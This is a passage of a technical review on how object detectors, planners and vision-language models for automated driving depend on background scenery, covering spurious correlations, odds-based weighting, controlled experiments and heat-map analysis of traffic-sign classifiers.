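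The same researchers proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that this bias is absent if the network is linear and appears once it has the nonlinear step that practical networks use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows theoretically that a network fits a spurious feature faster than the true one early in training if the spurious feature is frequent and strong enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, so that neither input is informative alone. A two-layer network can learn this rule from a known number of examples, but that number is not enough when the data also contain a simple spurious cue. This is probably because the network can already classify most training examples correctly from the cue, which leaves little error to drive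 the learning of the harder rule.

The design of convolutional networks also mixes objects with their surroundings. A unit in the first layer responds to a few neighbouring pixels. Each later layer combines outputs from the layer before, so a unit's receptive field, the patch of image that can influence it, grows with depth. After five layers of 3 × 3 filters it is 11 pixels wide, which is wider than the distant sign. Pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs into one, widens it faster. Son and colleagues note that deep layers therefore blend object and background features, and the network may not be able to tell them apart.

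Ordinary training does not correct for reliance on the background. It adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. *Noise or Signal* notes that any correlation that also holds in the test set can improve the score. The loss is the same whether a network recognises a wildlife warning by the deer on it or by the trees behind it, because it contains no term for whether a cue causes the label, results from it or merely accompanies it.

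### How much weight does the background deserve?

Probability theory gives a standard for the right amount of reliance. Take a classifier that has to decide between a wildlife warning (W) and a children warning (C), given what it sees of the sign (s) and of the background (b). If s and b are independent given the class, the odds are a product of three ratios:

P(W | s, b) / P(C | s, b) = [P(W) / P(C)] × [P(s | W) / P(s | C)] × [P(b | W) / P(b | C)]

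The first ratio is the prior odds, the second is the evidence from the sign, and the third is the evidence from the background. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proves an equivalent rule for the log odds.

Suppose the two signs are equally common, and the odds are 9 to 1 that a sign on a rural road warns of wildlife and 9 to 1 that a sign in a town warns of children. The real sign is a wildlife warning in every row below except the last.

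| What the camera sees | Sign evidence | Background evidence | Combined odds | Probability of "wildlife" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign in a town | 100 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 11.1 to 1 | 92% |
| Distant sign in a town | 2 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.22 to 1 | 18% |
| Distant sign on a rural road | 2 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Rural road, no sign visible | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The 18% is wrong for this sign, but it follows correctly from the evidence, because most signs that look like this in a town are children warnings. Suppose nine in ten signs of each kind stand in their usual setting, and the blurred shape of a distant sign points to the right class two times in three. A classifier that uses only shape is right 67% of the time. One that follows the odds rule always picks the class that matches the background, because odds of 9 to 1 from the background outweigh odds of 2 to 1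 from the shape, and it is right 90% of the time. But it gets every distant wildlife sign in a town wrong, while the shape-only classifier would get two in three of them right.

The last row is relevant to the sky images in the overinterpretation study. A classifier with two classes can justifiably reach 90% confidence from scenery alone, but ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000. If all the classes are equally likely beforehand, 90% confidence in "traffic light" is justified only if those patches of sky are about 9,000 times as likely in a picture of a traffic light as in the average picture of another class. That is hard to believe, because sky also appears behind airliners and flagpoles, so the network was giving the sky far more weight than was justified.

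Hermann and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. They trained it to classify birds on land and water backgrounds, varying how well the background predicted the label while keeping the bird itself 99% reliable as a predictor. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the background typical of the other class fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on those birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out its colour.

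Mixed features can cause a similar excess, because they break the independence condition. If the features that the network treats as evidence from the sign also contain some scenery, the network counts the background twice. In the worst case, the town's odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the probability for the clear wildlife sign drops from 92% to 55%.

### What context adds when an object is hard to see

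The odds rule implies that background should matter most when the object's own pixels carry little information, and people show that pattern. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) asked online volunteers to name an object after seeing it for a fifth of a second, either cropped to its bounding box or within the full photograph. For objects of 16 to 32 pixels, the full photograph raised accuracy from 14% to about two thirds, a factor of 4.7. For objects of 224 to 288 pixels, the factor was only 1.1. The researchers' own comparison network improved by a factor of 2.5 on the small objects and 1.05 on the large ones.

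Moderately blurring the background did not reduce its benefit to the volunteers, but cutting it into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the pieces did. A texture with the same low-level statistics as the scene gave them no help. The volunteers therefore seem to have used the scene's layout and meaning, not its colours, which is a reason to doubt that a few patches of sky provide useful context.

Scenes can also help people interpret an object without favouring a particular answer. Peelen (2025), in *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context*, describes a brain-imaging experiment with degraded pictures of animate and inanimate objects. Activity in the object-selective visual cortex distinguished the two kinds better when the object appeared in its scene, even though the scene alone gave no clue to which kind it was. The odds rule above leaves this out because it treats object and background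 as separate pieces of evidence. *Objects sharpen visual scene representations* gives an example in which recognising a scene as a road could help a person recognise a car-sized blob as a car, and then recognise its tail light. Critics have questioned the human evidence. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, recall that the early experiments used line drawings and forced choices, and that later researchers had difficulty replicating the effect.

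For detectors, Jamali and colleagues distinguish three levels of context: prior knowledge such as place and time, local context around the object, and global context from the whole image. Local context is often not enough to detect very small objects, because the neighbouring pixels are as uninformative as the object's own. Global context, such as other cars, buildings and the line of the road, can then narrow down where a car is likely to be and how large it should look. Context also helps with partly hidden objects. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) uses the scene type, and statistics on which objects occur in it, to correct the predicted labels of partly hidden groceries and litter.

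### What it costs in unusual settings

The same mechanism makes recognition worse when the setting is unusual. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and the network had more trouble recognising an object pasted into the wrong kind of scene than the same object with almost no surroundings. Peelen notes that people searching a scene may miss an object whose size doesn't fit its distance.

Newer models still have this problem. Gairola and colleagues tested models from five families on COCO photographs and found that recognition scores were 5.4 to 11 percentage points lower when objects appeared alongside atypical objects rather than typical ones. The gap was smaller for larger models but didn't disappear, and more pretraining data didn't narrow it. Some of the gap may not come from reliance on context, because photographs with unusual combinations of objects may also be harder in other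 ways.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, found a steeper drop in models that answer questions about images. They asked four models 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, then asked about other objects for which the scene in the same photographs suggested the wrong answer. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the models fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60, where guessing would give about 50. The models both missed objects that were present and reported objects that were absent. In the paper's examples, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. The test was small, and the second set of objects may also have been harder to see. On street scenes, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that whether a detector overlooked an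 inserted object depended more on the object's location than on what the object was.

These failures are a particular concern for driving because an unusual scene, such as a person on a motorway, can also be the most urgent. A system may become more accurate on ten thousand ordinary scenes but less accurate on the one where an error could do the most harm.

### Where acceptable reliance ends

Researchers disagree about when a background cue counts as spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, uses the strict statistical sense, in which a correlation is spurious if it is coincidental or comes from some external variable. By that standard, trees are a spurious cue for a wildlife warning however often they help. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as spurious, and they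 present evidence that discarding context can reduce accuracy. Cropping images to the object raised a ConvNeXt classifier's accuracy by 6.0 points on animals in rare settings and 1.9 points in common ones. But it lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model trained on images with text, by 5.0 points on the standard ImageNet validation images. Some of that loss may come from badly placed crops. Their method classifies both the crop and the full image, and keeps the answer with the higher weighted confidence.

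*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found no single standard for judging correlations. The test was whether the correlation generalises to new data in 44% of the papers, whether it is relevant to the task in 36% and whether it does harm in 28%, with some overlap. In others, it was whether a person would use the correlation. For a vehicle, the useful parts of these standards are whether the correlation between object and background is stable, whether the object's appearance can override the background and how much harm an error would do.

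A cue has to be stable across the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which a driving system is meant to work. Open sky behind traffic lights may be a stable cue on suburban main roads but a poor one under railway bridges. Eastwood and colleagues call a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every environment. In one of their synthetic tests, a stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in every environment, while an unstable one matched it 95% and 70% of the time in two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training gave 9.9% test accuracy, and a method that used only the stable feature reached about 75%. Their own method used unlabelled test data to relearn how the unstable feature related to the label, and reached 89%. An unstable cue can therefore still help, but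 the system has to detect that the cue's relationship to the label has changed, and this method needs a reliable stable predictor to start from.

Clear evidence from the object should also outweigh the background. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog pictures, accepts that people use context too, and calls a background feature harmful when it is enough to trigger a class with no object of that class in the image. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests for this with real photographs that contain only the suspect feature. This test can reveal when a network detects an object that isn't there, but not when an unusual background makes it miss a real one, so testers also need images of clearly visible objects in unusual places. A network can use the background without being easily misled by it. Among networks that *Noise or Signal* trained on the same data, the most accurate one classified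 bare backgrounds better than the least accurate one (45.7% against 41.5%), but lost less accuracy when a random background replaced a matching one (13 points against 22).

In a moving car, the evidence from a sign may outweigh the background too late. In the worked example, a wildlife sign in a town becomes the more likely answer only when the evidence from the sign itself favors it by more than 9 to 1, which happens as the car gets closer. Using the background therefore helps the network recognize wildlife signs earlier on rural roads but delays recognition in towns. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the car's braking distance.

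How much a system can rely on the background depends on the harm its errors could do. Mistaking a wildlife warning sign for a children warning sign does little harm, because both call for lower speed and attention to the roadside, but missing a red light can kill someone. Unfamiliar backgrounds may make detectors miss more objects. When *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed objects on new natural backgrounds, five detectors missed 90 to 227% more of them and reported 33 to 61% fewer false objects. The drop in false objects is partly due to the choice of backgrounds, which contained no detectable objects.

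A planner that receives probabilities can account for some errors being worse than others. If missing a hazard is ten times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. It would then still slow down for a real hazard whose estimated probability had dropped to 18% because of an unusual background. If perception passes on only the most likely label, the planner doesn't have the probability it needs to apply this rule.

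## How much do detectors and segmentation models depend on the scene?

Detectors and segmentation models do worse when the scene around an object changes. The measured loss ranges from about 3 to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the network and what the experimenters changed. Most of the experiments edited an image, or the network's internal representation of it, and compared the outputs before and after. Some used driving data, others used general photographs, and none tested a production vehicle's software.

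### Removing cars from the picture

In an early experiment, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested the effect of neighbouring objects rather than scenery. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, they erased one object at a time from a photograph and used a second network to fill the gap with a plausible background. They ran a segmentation model on both versions and scored each class by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect match scores 1. They counted a class as affected if its IoU changed by more than a set amount.

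Erasing cars from photographs affected the model's segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one picture, the model marked a sidewalk where there was none. The researchers concluded that the model often used cars to tell road from sidewalk, and they warned that this could be catastrophic in a self-driving car. However, their photographs came from ADE20K, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes.

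The painted patch could itself have changed the model's output. Shetty and colleagues reply that each class was affected by the removal of only a few specific objects, whereas poor painting would have affected every class. That is evidence against a general fault, but an erased car leaves a patch on or beside the road, where flaws would affect road and sidewalk more than other classes. The 21% and 22% also include any images in which the segmentation improved, because the count ignores the direction of the change.

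Unedited photographs avoid the painting problem. The model's IoU was 0.86 for road and 0.67 for sidewalk in 258 images with cars, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 in 149 images without cars. But streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, such as paths without kerbs. A second model, trained to rely less on nearby objects, still reached only 0.46 for sidewalk in images without cars, compared with 0.65 in images with them. Much of the gap may therefore come from the scenes rather than the missing cars.

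The same team found stronger effects in image classifiers, using COCO photographs. In one example, the keyboard classifier scored a desk with monitors but no keyboard higher (4.67) than the same desk with the keyboard but no monitors (1.99). The computer-mouse classifier made this kind of error in more than 90% of cases, despite an average precision of 0.88 on ordinary test images.

### Road and sky in a street-scene detector

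In 2024, Son and colleagues took a detector trained on Cityscapes street scenes and set its internal features to zero wherever the labels marked road, then did the same for sky. Zeroing the road hurt detection far more than zeroing the sky, especially for small vehicles. This fits the idea that background matters more when an object has few pixels of its own.

They measured the effect with a "droprate", the share of labelled objects that the detector found in the original image minus the share that it still found after the change. For cars and road in Cityscapes, the droprate was 0.76 − 0.65 = 0.11. The detector therefore lost about one in seven of the cars it had found. Other combinations gave very different values:

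| Dataset | Objects | Background removed | Droprate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cars | Road | 0.11 |
| Virtual KITTI (computer-generated) | Cars | Buildings | 0.03 |
| KITTI | Buses | Sky | 0.11 |
| KITTI | Buses | Vegetation | 0.05 |
| KITTI | Trains | Vegetation | 0.44 |

Detection of cars in Virtual KITTI hardly depended on any single part of the scene, since no other background had a larger effect than buildings. KITTI has only 19 buses and 18 trains, so the droprate of 0.11 for buses and sky means that the detector lost two buses. Son and colleagues also report a normalised droprate, which shows how strongly one background affects a class compared with the other backgrounds. It is 0.67 for buses and sky, but this is weak evidence of a strong dependence because it comes from so few buses.

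On this evidence, the sky matters little for detecting vehicles. The experiment didn't test whether it matters for traffic lights, because the Cityscapes detector covered only people, riders and six kinds of vehicle. The most important part of the background may well be different for traffic lights, because they often hang against the sky while cars stand on the road. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the sky examples from the overinterpretation study.

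The comparison between road and sky is also confounded by their distance from the vehicles and the area they cover. Road touches the lower edge of nearly every vehicle, so zeroing it also damages features that describe the vehicle's outline. Sky is usually further from the vehicles and covers less of the image. The damage to the outline would be worst for small vehicles, whose edges make up more of their area, so it could produce the same pattern as a dependence on context. Zeroing equally large areas at equal distances from the vehicles would help separate the two explanations.

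Son and colleagues give one example in which they masked pixels instead of zeroing features. In an image from the driving simulator CARLA, the detector YOLOv8 found three of four vehicles, but only one after they masked the road. A single simulated image shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it does.

### Street objects on random backgrounds

Replacing the whole background has a larger effect than zeroing one part of it. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) cut the labelled objects out of street images and blended them into pictures chosen at random from 20,000 background photographs. They compared detectors by mAP50, the mean over classes of average precision, where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 50%. The table gives mAP50 on a scale from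 0 to 100.

| Detector | Dataset | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cityscapes | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| ALDI++ | Cityscapes | 70.1 | 50.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Cityscapes | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | KITTI | 44.7 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Virtual KITTI | 82.1 | 67.1 |

ALDI++ is a method for adapting a detector to new conditions, in this case fog. It scored higher than the plain ResNet-50 detector on both versions of Cityscapes, but its score still fell by more than 19 points. The original images in the Virtual KITTI row were also the training images, so some of the drop in that row may reflect the loss of scenes the network had memorised.

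When the researchers put all the Cityscapes objects on one background picture, and did this with five different pictures, the ResNet-50 detector averaged 47.6 with a standard deviation of 12.7. Some pictures must have done much more harm than others. This is a severe test because the pictures did not have to resemble places where a car might drive. It removes all normal context, whereas a real vehicle that enters an unfamiliar district still sees a road.

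Experiments on general photographs also show that detectors depend on the scene, but the measured size of the effect varies widely. The 90 to 227% rise in missed detections that Zlotnikov and colleagues found in *ContextShift* came from 1,079 COCO photographs with one object each. COCO is not a driving dataset, although the 30 object classes tested included cars, buses and traffic lights. The percentages are relative to the misses on the original photographs, so a detector that missed 10 objects in 100 there would miss between 19 and 33 after such a rise. Average precision fell by only 7 to 22% on the same backgrounds, so a tester using that score alone would have underestimated the problem.

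In photographs with several objects, misses of the tested object rose by 24 to 72%. The result also depended on how the researchers grouped the backgrounds for averaging, so the direction of the effect on missed objects is less certain than the headline range suggests. When they grouped backgrounds only by how often the object and the scene occur together, the change in misses ranged from −15% to +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the originals. Zlotnikov and colleagues call the effect robust because the total number of predictions fell under every grouping, but that total includes false detections, which fall anyway on backgrounds without detectable objects.

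Some detectors are barely affected by a new background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a test of a seal detector on 44 seal photographs, each edited to show the seal in 15 new environments, including offices and cities. The detector missed the seal in only 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%. The test was made easier by using only photographs in which the detector had already found the seal with sufficient confidence. It did worst on beach backgrounds, where it missed 32% of the seals, perhaps because sand and rock obscured their features. A background can therefore hide an object that resembles it, even if the detector doesn't use the scene as evidence.

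### Which backgrounds make objects disappear?

To find out which backgrounds do the most harm, Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how well each object fits each type of scene. They paired objects with 365 scene categories and scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Gairola and colleagues applied to pairs of objects. They got the counts by running a detector on about 1.8 million photographs of places. Pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. A high score doesn't mean that a composite looks realistic.

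They also separated two ways of missing an object. In the first, the detector placed a box on the object but scored it below the cutoff, here 0.25, so a lower cutoff would recover the object. In the second, it produced no suitable candidate box, so changing the cutoff would not help. The researchers counted a candidate as present if a box overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and scored at least 0.01.

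| NPMI between object and new background | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unsuitable backgrounds mainly stop detectors from forming candidates. The data only partly support this, because the score column covers only objects that had a candidate both before and after the swap. An object whose score fell from 0.6 to 0.005 would be dropped from that column and counted as a missing candidate, even though the cause was a loss of confidence. The practical conclusion still holds, because a driving system can't usefully lower its cutoff below 0.01. On plain or noisy artificial backgrounds, candidates and scores fell by similar amounts.

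The detectors did best when the object and background were nearly unrelated, not when they matched. The researchers suggest that in a matching scene, detectors rely on the object having a narrow range of lighting, scale and position, and a pasted object falls outside that range. The street backgrounds used for cars also had no other vehicles or people in them, which is unusual for a street and may be a simpler explanation.

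### How much of the drop is a compositing artefact?

Pasting an object into another picture can leave unnatural edges, lighting or scale, and a detector may fail because of these artefacts rather than the new scene. Son and colleagues' 2025 results allow a rough estimate of the artefacts' effect. They built a version of the ResNet-50 detector that receives the true outlines of all objects and uses them, at one early layer, to separate object and background features. Even this version's score fell from 73.6 to 59.8 when the Cityscapes backgrounds changed.

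The plain detector lost 22.3 points and the one with outlines lost 13.8. If pasting caused all of the 13.8-point loss, context would account for only about 8.5 of the plain detector's 22.3 points. But the later layers of the modified network still mix object and background, so context probably explains some of the 13.8 points too. A better control would paste each object back into its own scene with the same blending, but none of the 20 test sets in Son and colleagues' benchmark does this.

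They also ran a test without pasting, in which they left the images unchanged and multiplied the background features inside the network by factors between 0.5 and 2.75. The mAP50 of ALDI++ then ranged from 63.1 to 71.8 on Cityscapes and from 25.9 to 50.3 on KITTI, which it had not trained on. So the background affects detection even without cut edges, although features are never amplified this way on the road.

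Zlotnikov and colleagues varied the quality of the blending, from a raw cut-out to strong smoothing with matched brightness. The relation between NPMI and missed objects had the same shape in all five settings, but the number of missed objects changed. Blending therefore doesn't explain why detectors miss more objects against some backgrounds than others, though it may explain some of the misses overall.

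Their check on unedited photographs is the best evidence that the pattern isn't only an artefact. They gave each of 36,335 objects in ordinary COCO images an NPMI value for its actual scene and sorted the objects by that value into five equal groups. The detectors again did best in the middle group. They missed 29 to 66% more objects in the least compatible group and 8 to 23% more in the most compatible group. These photographs have no pasted edges, but the groups may differ in ways other than compatibility. An object in an unlikely scene may be small or half hidden, and a car in a car park may be behind other cars. The check therefore shows a link between scene and misses in real images, but doesn't prove that the scene causes the misses.

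### Judging distance from position in the image

A vehicle also has to know how far away an object is, and here a network can lean on the object's position in the image. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from one camera image, using driving data from KITTI. Two simple rules could give the distance Z to a car:

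Z = f × H / h (from size)

Z = f × Y / y (from position)

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height, and h is its height in the image. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the car touches the ground in the image. The second rule works for any object but assumes flat ground and a known camera angle.

To see which rule the network followed, the researchers pasted cars into street images to simulate up to three times their original distance. When they changed both size and position, MonoDepth estimated the distance correctly. When they changed only the position, it still estimated the distance, but with a slight overestimate and more scatter. When they changed only the size, its estimate didn't change. The first condition also works as a control for pasting, since artefacts did not stop the network from judging distance there.

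An object's vertical position in the image is a reliable cue to its distance only when the camera's angle is known. A car pitches when it brakes, which moves the horizon up or down in the image. MonoDepth's estimates reflected only about 60 to 70% of such shifts. For example, if a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 700 pixels, a car that touches the ground 35 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away. If the horizon shifts by 10 pixels and the network corrects for 65% of that, the remaining error of 3.5 pixels changes the estimated distance to about 27 or 33 metres, depending on the direction of the shift.

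The network also needed a visible edge where an object meets the road. It treated a fridge and a dog pasted into images as flat road surface. When the researchers drew a shadow beneath them, it detected the dog and the lower part of the fridge. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow under it. Such shadows are part of the background, but they helped determine whether the network detected an obstacle at all. The study covers one network and one dataset, and the researchers note that other depth networks may behave differently.

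### Planners that react to the wrong part of the scene

For end-to-end driving models, researchers measure how far the planned path moves when part of the scene changes. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with SparseDrive, a planner tested on the public driving dataset nuScenes. SparseDrive represents each detected road user as a separate set of numbers, called a query. The researchers neutralised one query at a time and recorded how the plan changed. They then judged whether each road user could physically matter, based on its class, its overlap with the car's path and the time to a possible collision.

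On average, a relevant road user moved the plan 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant road user moved it as much as a relevant one. The result depends on the researchers' formula for relevance, which gives little weight to static objects outside the car's path, even though a careful human driver might slow down for a parked van that could hide a child. Guo and colleagues mention a planner that brakes near a particular building façade as a possible failure, but removing the queries of road users can't show whether SparseDrive does that.

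Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the usual error scores by less than 0.1 metres. These scores compare the planned path with the one a human driver took. A planner can score well while hardly using its cameras, because a car that has been going straight at a steady speed will usually continue to do so. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces this shortcut to designs that combine the vehicle's own motion with the scene, which lets the planner rely on the motion alone. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner with no perception that achieved competitive scores on an early benchmark, given only the vehicle's state, navigation command and past path.

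Newer benchmarks try to close this gap. According to *Driving on Memory*, the NAVSIM benchmark removes scenes that a planner could handle by keeping a constant velocity, and scores the rest in a short simulation. Its developers report that planners with sensors now do better than those given only the vehicle's motion. Planners that ignore the image still complicate any test for background reliance, because they produce the same path whatever the background. A stable path is therefore reassuring only if the planner also reacts when something relevant changes.

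In simulators, some planners react to a familiar set of objects regardless of where the objects are. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) examined a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images and had learned to steer around roadworks in its own lane. It still swerved when the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, and it failed to react when they removed the cones but left the obstacle in place. Better cameras wouldn't fix this error, because the planner already had the exact position of every object.

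*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that removing all surrounding vehicles also made the models drive worse, although it should make the task easier. The paper suggests that the models partly used other vehicles as a spurious cue. Empty roads may also have been rare in training, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the decline.

The simulator itself can create such cues. *Fail2Drive* (2026) points out that in version 2 of CARLA, pedestrians appear only when they matter to the scenario. A model trained there may learn to brake for any pedestrian, including a crowd standing on the pavement, though this correlation between pedestrians and braking doesn't hold on real streets.

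### Vision-language models can answer without looking

Many vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, have the opposite weakness to a detector that relies on the sky. They answer questions about a road scene without using much of the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) replaced the camera images with black ones, and a large share of the models lost little or no accuracy. The models could infer some answers from the questions alone. A question might mention which camera captured a vehicle and where, and "going ahead" is a good guess for most vehicles in traffic.

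*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) found a clearer difference between models on multiple-choice questions about driving in different regions. LLaVA-1.6-7B, the weakest of the four, scored within about two points with or without the image. The three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points without the image but only 1 to 4 points with a blurred one. The small loss from blurring suggests that they used the coarse layout of the scene more than details such as the text of a sign. They also frequently made errors by misreading signs and lane markings.

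*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and no special training for driving. They gave confident answers even when the image was blank. With the real image, the best model answered 78% of the weather questions correctly, but overall accuracy hid a strong bias toward one answer in some of the others. SmolVLM was right on 86% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 44% of those whose answer was "yes", so it would often have failed to confirm that the driver needed to act.

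Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes without changing the layout. The models changed their answers less than they should have. The question was about the scenery, so ignoring it was a mistake. If the artificial weather was unconvincing, though, some of the unchanged answers may have been reasonable.

Models that plan a route can also use text as a shortcut. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that the plans of vision-language driving models followed information supplied in words rather than the reasoning the models had written out. So if a model's output gives a red light as the reason for braking, that is weak evidence that the light determined the plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes to test this by erasing the named object from the camera image,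 running the model again, and checking whether the explanation and path change.

Results for one such model may not apply to another. Mammen (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, degraded the images given to five models, including NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5. The effects on accuracy and on the reliability of the models' confidence varied with the model, the dataset, and the number of camera views or frames the model received.

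## How much does sign and traffic-light recognition depend on the background, and do heat maps reveal it?

Sign classifiers use the background, but in the best-controlled experiment so far, the background changed their accuracy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Hardly anyone seems to have measured the effect for traffic lights. Much of the evidence comes from heat maps (attribution maps), which score how much each region of an image contributed to the output, so that evidence is only as reliable as the maps.

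Sielemann and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, ran the controlled experiment. Real photographs of town and country differ in many ways at once, so they rendered artificial signs and controlled the scenery.

### Six datasets of artificial signs

The six datasets share the same 82 classes of German signs, with 500 training images and 600 test images per class. They differ only in scenery and camera angle. In three of them, each sign stands in its usual setting, which may be urban, natural or either. In the other three, the scenery is shuffled. Each group of three includes one dataset with frontal views only, one with moderate camera variation and one with strong variation.

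The backgrounds come from 70 urban and 70 natural panoramas, which also light the sign, so the setting can affect how the sign looks. Thirteen of the urban panoramas show night scenes, compared with four of the natural ones. A network could therefore infer something about the setting from the sign's brightness, and a heat map would show this as attention to the sign.

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, gives some idea of how realistic the images are. A network trained only on artificial signs from this rendering software correctly classified 98.2% of the real signs in the German benchmark, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on real signs. The network trained on real signs correctly classified only 87.4% of the artificial ones. The researchers consider the images good enough for training but note that test data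 must meet much higher requirements.

### How Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM score the background

Sielemann and colleagues made heat maps with two widely used methods. One of them, Kernel SHAP, divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid of blocks, masks 1,000 random combinations of them, and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a linear model with one weight per block. The weights approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A block's Shapley value is the change in the score when that block is unmasked, averaged over every order in which the blocks could be unmasked.

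Grad-CAM uses the network's internal values instead. A late layer of the network produces a stack of coarse feature maps A_k, each of which shows where one learned feature is active. Grad-CAM computes α_k, the average gradient of the class score with respect to map k, and combines the maps:

heat map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

It then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Units in late layers have large receptive fields, so a high value on the sign may partly reflect pixels beside it.

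Either map yields a pixel ratio:

pixel ratio = positive attribution on the sign / positive attribution in the whole image

A ratio of 1 means that all the positive attribution falls on the sign. The rendering software supplies the sign's exact outline, which somebody would have to draw for a photograph. The earlier paper assumed that a higher ratio was always better, and the later study tested that assumption.

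### Training on usual scenery slightly lowered the ratio

The researchers trained three networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny and the older ResNet50. They computed pixel ratios on 16,400 frontal test images with the usual scenery. The table shows the ratios for networks trained on frontal views.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, shuffled scenery | Kernel SHAP, usual scenery | Grad-CAM, shuffled scenery | Grad-CAM, usual scenery |
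|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

With Kernel SHAP, training on usual scenery lowered the ratio in eight of nine comparisons (three networks at three levels of camera variation), but by at most 0.026. The networks therefore seem to have used the background slightly more when they could learn a link between sign and setting. The level of camera variation had no clear effect.

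Grad-CAM showed the same direction in seven of the nine comparisons, with differences of up to 0.128. For ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP showed opposite directions, so a developer who used only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion about that network. The two methods also rank the networks differently. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that larger networks attend more to the background. Grad-CAM supports this for the two ConvNeXt networks, but Kernel SHAP gives the larger one a slightly higher ratio at every level of camera variation.

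The researchers call the trend significant because the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP, but those intervals only cover variation between images. The ratios come from one trained copy of each network per dataset. Carter and colleagues found that copies that differ only in their random starting values can rely on different pixels. Repeating the training would show whether a difference of 0.026 is larger than the usual variation between copies.

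### The effect on accuracy was tiny

Networks trained on usual scenery did worst when the scenery was shuffled in 16 of 18 comparisons, as expected if networks learn the link between sign and setting. The comparisons include two saved versions of each training run, so only nine are independent. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, averaged over three training runs, with the approximate number of errors on the 49,200 test images.

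| Training scenery | Tested on usual scenery | Tested on shuffled scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 99.89% (54 errors) | 99.80% (98 errors) |
| Shuffled | 99.88% (59 errors) | 99.83% (84 errors) |

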